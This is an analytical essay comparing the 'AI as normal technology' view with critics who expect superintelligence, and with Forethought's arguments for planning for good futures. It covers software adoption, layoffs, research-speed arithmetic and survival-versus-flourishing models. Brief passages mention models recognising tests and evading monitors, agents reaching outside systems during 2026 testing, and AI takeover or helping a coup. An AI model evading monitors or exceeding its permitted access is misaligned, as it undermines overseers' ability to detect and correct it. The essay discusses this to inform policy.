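A deeper objection, from critics who expect superintelligence, is that such a system could find weaknesses that no defender knew to look for. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI, since defenders would have advanced systems too. Defenders could also examine a suspect model's internal workings and put several independent barriers in its way.

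In the 2026 critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that chess players used to make a similar argument. After the computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997, Garry Kasparov kept claiming that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, the person no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example but attribute it to speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also cites protein structure prediction, where human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

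AlphaFold is a good counterexample to the claim about speed. But scientists decide what to do with its predictions, so it doesn't show that a more capable system would escape their control. It matters more whether defenders can trust their own AI. They probably can if the attackers are criminals. But if the attacker is a misaligned system, and the defenders rely on copies of it or on something it helped to build, their defences may already have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", but it is a difficult one because models can recognise tests and learn to evade monitors.

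Resilience also depends on having time to learn. After an attack on ten hospitals, others can repair the same flaw, but an engineered pathogen might spread around the world from a single release. oliviahelens considers this the most concrete catastrophic danger because it doesn't require AI to act on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without restricting AI. Those checks would help no matter who designed the pathogen, although a single failure could still be disastrous. oliviahelens says the essay's recommendations on resilience could still be sound even if the criticism of the rest of it is right.

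### Software, where AI spread quickly

The original essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. By June 2026, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor were calling adoption in the profession exceptionally rapid. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, some companies now write very little code by hand, and AI has written about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So diffusion can be fast in at least one field. Agents might speed it up elsewhere too, because a firm doesn't have to rebuild everything around an agent that can use its existing programs.

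Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even this rapid adoption has not caused mass layoffs, in a field with few regulatory barriers. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), they compare software work to a sandwich in which people decide what to build, execute the plan and deliver the result. AI speeds up the middle. Suppose execution takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The work then takes

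0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55

of its former time, so the engineer works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if execution took no time at all, the engineer would be only twice as fast.

This limit holds only while people do the deciding and delivering. In an interview quoted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely, and that people will keep the rest because they can't foresee everything that might go wrong. Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, found that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, which partly supports Narayanan's prediction. But they also see mounting evidence that agents can work nearly alone on some tasks for very long periods, which would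 leave people a smaller share of the work.

Unreliable agents still need supervision. The Berkman Klein Center reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. If an agent gets 90% of tasks right and always fails on the same tenth, a company could give those tasks to people. If it fails on a different tenth each time, somebody has to check all of its work.

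Software work has also changed before. DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, notes that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. Thirty years later that number had halved to 250,000, but there were also 2.25 million software developers, and total employment in the two occupations had grown fivefold. If AI caused a similar change in three years, workers would have far less time to retrain.

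### Which side the evidence favours

The economic results up to 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the expectation of sudden mass unemployment. British adoption figures also suggest that AI is spreading slowly. One firm in four uses it, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms do. If all firms were the same size, fewer than about 8% of all employees would be using AI at work, though the true share could be higher if large firms adopted it more often. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models and has 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made a prediction about their profession that he has since withdrawn.

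Official records of AI layoffs are less informative. In March 2025 New York became the first state to add a box about AI to the form employers file before large layoffs. Willison (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cites the first year of filings and concludes that the data still don't show AI causing mass unemployment. But an employer may not know how much AI contributed to a layoff, or may prefer not to say.

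Planners can learn much less about superintelligence from normal economic statistics. If it emerged from AI research inside one company, as in *AI 2027*, growth and unemployment could look normal until shortly beforehand, so normal figures are only weak evidence against it.

Progress towards self-improving AI would be a better test. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. They still doubt that it would produce superintelligence, because a better design doesn't remove outside obstacles such as regulation or the need for real-world experiments. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity and that he isn't very worried about self-improvement. The next month, he and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended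 AI research, but two are too few to justify much confidence about the next few years.

The 2026 incidents in which developers' agents reached outside systems support the critics on one important point, that agents can harm outsiders during training and testing. The original essay says that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. The incidents also make it harder to believe that badly behaved systems will always fail in minor roles before anyone gives them dangerous access. But people could still stop the agents, and better isolation and narrower permissions are the kind of engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Governments have good reason to supervise development more closely than the essay proposes, even if they don't expect superintelligence.

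Two of the essay's predictions remain open. It predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that events are already refuting both. It cites a projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in debates. Neither refutes the predictions, because matching the best forecasters isn't outperforming them, and changing your mind in a debate doesn't harm your interests. The forecasting prediction could still fail fairly soon.

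### Useful on either view, but first?

A measure that helps on either view may still help too little on one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put a probability on superintelligence, but rejecting nonproliferation is also a bet. Suppose restrictions would do 10 units of harm if AI is normal and prevent 190 if superintelligence is coming. Their expected value is positive whenever the chance of superintelligence is above

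10 / (10 + 190) = 5%

A government that rejected them would be acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not it named a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor could dispute the 190. They think restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely by concentrating power and drawing attention away from other defences. They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. That argument is persuasive against a rule that only delays a model's spread by three months, but less so against limits on the largest training runs. Inspectors could enforce those limits for a time by watching advanced chips, and even a few years could be valuable if governments used them to prepare.

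The two camps also agree on some measures that neither would have to postpone. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supports keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, requiring developers to be transparent, arranging independent audits and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored. Some of these measures would restrict developers, so they go beyond helping society absorb harm.

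Open release of the most capable models is much harder to justify as an early step, because a government that later changed its mind couldn't undo it. The government could expand its cyber defences and hire technical experts now, then decide on each open release once it knows more about what the model can do.

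## The case for planning for success

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for ordinary harms from AI, while others put preventing loss of control first. Neither camp spends much time on what people should do with very capable AI that obeys them. William MacAskill, a philosopher who works with Forethought, thinks this is a serious omission. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he says that altruists who care about the long-term future tend to focus on ensuring survival. Government frameworks have a similar gap. The UK office left favourable scenarios out of its 2023 set, and its 2026 set still has no scenario with superhuman AI under human control.

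*The case for trying to make good futures better*, by a Forethought employee, estimates that around ten people work specifically towards a near-best long-term future. This is a rough guess, and it excludes people, such as campaigners for justice, who may improve the same future without describing their work that way.

### A century of research in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a good outcome depends on more than alignment. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves so quickly that its combined research ability soon far exceeds humanity's. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect one to force people to make many large decisions within a few years, including some that cannot wait for an aligned superintelligence. Many others who expect superintelligence think that everything depends on alignment, because people will lose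 control if it fails and can ask the AI to solve their other problems if it succeeds.

The argument starts from how fast research effort grows. The number of human researchers rises by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year AI systems need about a tenth as much computing power as the year before to do the same work, while the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply AI research effort by 25 each year. This growth makes little difference to total research effort while AI does a small share of the work, but a very large difference once AI does as much as people do.

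Ten times as many researchers would not make technology advance ten times as fast, because they would often duplicate each other's work. In the model MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a tenfold speed-up needs 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. Ideas also get harder to find, so effort would have to keep growing by 40% a year to maintain that speed. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires effort to grow by a factor of about

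21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year after AI matches human researchers, or nearly ten-million-fold over the decade. The margin for error may be smaller than this suggests. In a footnote, they consider a world in which more and more research has to wait for experiments that can only be done one after another. There, ten million times the effort raises technological growth to 19.6% a year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Growth of 15% would be a tenfold speed-up. They concede that the case is then no longer clear, but point out that fast progress in mathematics and software could make up for slow progress in medicine. However, a century of progress in mathematics would probably raise fewer urgent political questions than a century of progress in weapons, medicine and space travel.

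To show what such a decade might be like, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

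People and institutions would not speed up with the technology. In the United States, a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If change were ten times faster, a month's delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now.

### Could aligned AI do the planning later?

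Suppose 20 researchers spend five years studying how to govern advanced AI, producing 100 person-years of work. 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert, could do the same amount in less than nine hours. By that arithmetic, anyone who expects alignment to succeed should work on alignment and leave everything else until afterwards.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for more capable AI. Drug-discovery AI would soon do better at most of what a chemist could achieve today by searching for new drugs by hand. They think nanotechnology can mostly wait too. But a problem can't wait if it arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, an executive or general might seize power with AI that is well short of superintelligence. Any superintelligence that came later would then take orders from that person, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance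 of power.

Other solutions take time that more intelligence can't easily shorten. Politicians serve terms of several years, treaties take years to negotiate, and a minister can't absorb a decade of background reading in a weekend. Some officials may also lack access to AI help. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. Early work on security and procurement could give them that access before they make the most important decisions.

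People might also ignore good advice. *The case for trying to make good futures better* points out that nobody consulted moral philosophers before building the first factory farm, and doubts that the world would give up meat because a superintelligence said eating it was wrong.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning and China has 20%, and the winner would control everything. Suppose also that each country values a share *x* of the world's resources at √x, so that the first trillion dollars matters more to it than the hundredth. They could race, or agree beforehand to split the resources 80–20.

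| | Expected value of racing | Value of the agreed share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| China | 0.2 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |

Both do better by agreeing. Once the United States has won, however, it can get a value of 1 by keeping everything, so it has no reason to offer the deal and would have a reason to break one it had already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging, though they hope AI could help verify and enforce them. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause before it had won anything, so a written promise between rivals would need stronger backing.

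These examples are evidence against the general claim that planning can wait, but they don't justify every kind of early planning. Nobody in 1925 could have foreseen most of the following century. A detailed plan for an economy run by superintelligence will probably be obsolete before anyone needs it. But a court with the technical staff to oversee a government's use of AI could be useful under many plans.

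### How much survival leaves undecided

A second argument concerns how good the future would be if people did keep control. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, divides the value of the future into two factors:

value of the future ≈ S × F

*S*, for surviving, is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that leaves the future worth almost nothing, such as extinction or a permanent takeover by AI with worthless goals. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if people avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

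MacAskill's illustration puts the chance of survival (*S*) at 80% and the value of a surviving future (*F*) at 10% of the best feasible future, which is close to his own view. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making a surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as making survival certain.

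Nobody can remove either problem completely, but comparing smaller improvements gives a similar result. Raising *F* by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising *S* by one point.

The first four rows of this table use estimates from MacAskill and from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), and the last two rows are invented.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future, given survival | Second gain divided by first |
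|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.5 |

The second gain is larger whenever *S* is greater than *F*. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the likely outcome, as Barnett and Scher do, can therefore accept the model and still put survival first.

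#### The assumptions behind 10%

The model assumes that nearly all the value at stake lies in the far future, that a future after a catastrophe has about zero value, and that a future in which we survive has positive value. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter expects the future to be neutral in value on average, because humans may change so much. If so, survival would add no value by itself. Moorhouse replies that he and MacAskill left out futures with negative value to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely.

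The low value of *F* is the most important assumption, and it is mainly a moral one. MacAskill thinks a society like today's but without poverty, war or serious disease might fall far short of the best feasible future, even though most people would probably be delighted with it, because getting a single large moral question wrong could lose most of the value. For example, people might build a prosperous civilisation on the labour of AI systems that suffer. A finance minister who thinks a world without poverty, war or disease is about 90% as good as possible would be in the fifth row, where survival comes first.

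Forethought adds that the worlds most in need of rescue may be the least worth rescuing. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. Average *F* is 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world is badly run is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%. The expected value of the rescued future is then only

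0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

so the rescue does about a fifth as much good as the average suggested.

#### Can anyone improve the far future?

Forethought says that if the case for working on flourishing fails, it is probably because such work achieves too little. People today may be no more able to improve the long-run future than cavemen were to improve the twenty-first century. Forethought estimates that improving flourishing (*F*) has about 100 times the scale of improving survival (*S*) and is 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Combining these guesses would put work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times ahead of work on survival. Forethought sensibly does not rely on these numbers, and claims only that work on flourishing is at least roughly comparable to work on survival.

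To answer the caveman objection, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* looks for effects that could easily have gone another way, would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and would predictably make the future better or worse. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make such effects possible. A constitution depends on later generations to interpret and defend it, but an AI-run institution could keep an exact copy of its original goals and pursue them for millions of years. This shows at most that people could make an arrangement permanent, not that they will do so soon. If it is possible, people today could prevent a bad arrangement from becoming permanent, which cavemen could not do.

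MacAskill writes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that the case for this work "stands or falls" with the actions people can take. He describes the actions he lists as only potential ones. A planner can therefore reasonably fund research into what would help before funding a large programme.

### Planning on the worlds where alignment succeeds

Another argument for planning for success applies regardless of how good the future might be. If a project can succeed only in worlds where people solve alignment, its planners should ask what those worlds are like. Those worlds may differ from the most likely one, especially in when AGI arrives.

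*When you plan according to your AI timelines*, a forum post, estimates a 70% chance that AGI will arrive within 20 years. If alignment eventually succeeds, its very rough estimate is about 30 years, because in most of those worlds people gained extra time, either by agreeing to delay AGI or by using a more limited AI to help them do so.

An invented example shows how this changes the dates. Suppose AGI could arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2055, and that alignment is more likely to succeed if researchers have more time. Multiplying each date's probability by its chance of success gives 0.06, 0.10 and 0.12. Dividing each product by their total, 0.28, gives the shares in the fourth column.

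| AGI arrives | Probability | Chance that alignment succeeds | Share of successful worlds | Share of leverage for alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 10% | 21% | 39% |
| 2040 | 25% | 40% | 36% | 43% |
| 2055 | 15% | 80% | 43% | 17% |
| Average date | 2036 | | 2044 | 2039 |

Someone who plans for the most likely date, 2030, might spend the next few years improving tests for today's models. But in 79% of the successful worlds, AGI arrives in 2040 or later, which leaves time to train new researchers, negotiate a treaty and set up an inspectorate.

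Several commenters on the post object that alignment researchers should not choose their work this way. In the 2055 worlds alignment usually succeeds without them, so they should weight each date by probability times leverage. One suggests the formula

probability of the date × p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the chance of success. This again favours worlds where the outcome is in doubt. The weights are 0.054, 0.06 and 0.024, which give the last column. The average date moves back to 2039, and 2055 becomes the least important date instead of the most important.

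The objection is right about alignment research, but the fourth column still applies to other work. A national dividend or a law on AI rights helps only if people keep control. If it would help equally at any date, the correct weight for each date is its probability times the chance of success. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* separates the two kinds of work in much the same way.

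### If control fails, or people assume it won't

A plan to share the wealth from AI is useless if AI takes control from everyone, so the usual approach is to multiply the plan's value by the chance that people keep control. If that chance is 80%, the plan loses only a fifth of its value, but at 5% it loses nearly all of it, and the money spent on it would probably do more good elsewhere.

Some planning for success could also help if control fails, or make failure less likely. An agreement to share the gains would give rival countries less reason to cut corners on safety. Forethought suggests that developers try to give AI values that would lead it to produce a good future even if it disempowered people. This is less reliable, because a developer that failed to make the AI obey might also have failed to give it the intended values. It could still help after a partial failure, in which the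 AI learned to care about people's welfare but not to accept correction.

Complacency is a more practical worry. A planner who writes "AGI: 2044" in a strategy might treat the date as a deadline, even though AGI would most likely arrive in 2030. The forum post argues that the extra years exist mostly because somebody worked to gain them, so that work is urgent. A commenter warns that people may still be tempted to adjust such calculations until they are comfortable with the result.

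Planners can guard against this by including the steps that lead to success. If a scenario opens with aligned superintelligence in 2044, they should specify which countries agreed to a delay, when they signed and how they checked on each other. If the countries sign in 2028 in the scenario but no talks have begun by 2027, officials can see that events are diverging from it.

### Decisions that need early work

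| Decision | Why it would be hard to reverse | Possible early work |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands automated armies and the best AI | The people in command could block any change | Divide control while nobody knows who would gain most |
| What AI does when an order may be illegal | Later systems could inherit the first standards | Write and test rules for disputed orders |
| How rival powers share the gains | A winner has little reason to share | Negotiate before anyone has won |
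| Who may claim resources in space | Whoever arrives first may be able to keep them | Agree on rules for claims and distant missions |
| Which rights digital minds have | Either mistreatment or a transfer of power could become permanent | Study limited rights before granting political ones |
| Which promises AI may enforce for ever | Both sides could be bound after they regret it | Require end dates or a way out |

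Developers already partly control the second decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI system told both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders. Its developer has to decide how sure the system must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If the threshold is too high, the system could help with a coup, and if it is too low, it might refuse lawful orders in an emergency.

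Digital minds are AI systems that might have experiences and interests of their own. Nobody knows how to tell whether a given system has them. Companies may train AI to seem human because customers like it, or to deny having feelings because that is convenient, so a system's statements about itself are poor evidence. A right to refuse some tasks or leave cruel conditions would be a fairly cautious start, but letting each running copy vote would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

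MacAskill and Moorhouse think decisions about space have an unusually early deadline, even though they may seem the easiest to postpone. In 2025 they expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, based mostly on correspondence with senior international officials. The last significant agreement has lasted nearly 60 years. They suggest that missions beyond the Solar System should require wide international consent, because later probes might never catch up with the first. A few diplomats and lawyers could work on this without taking much away from alignment work.

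Early rules can also make early mistakes permanent. MacAskill prefers to aim for *viatopia*, a state in which society can steer itself towards a very good future without deciding in advance what that future is. This aim favours rules that keep choices open, such as a temporary ban on distant space missions, over rules that settle how people should use other star systems.

Some rules could take effect only when they are needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that limits on claiming space resources might start once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. For the intelligence explosion, they propose an agreed trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Governments could also let emergency rules lapse after ten years unless renewed. That would make mistakes easier to correct, but a company or country that expected to be much stronger by then could wait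 for the rules to lapse.
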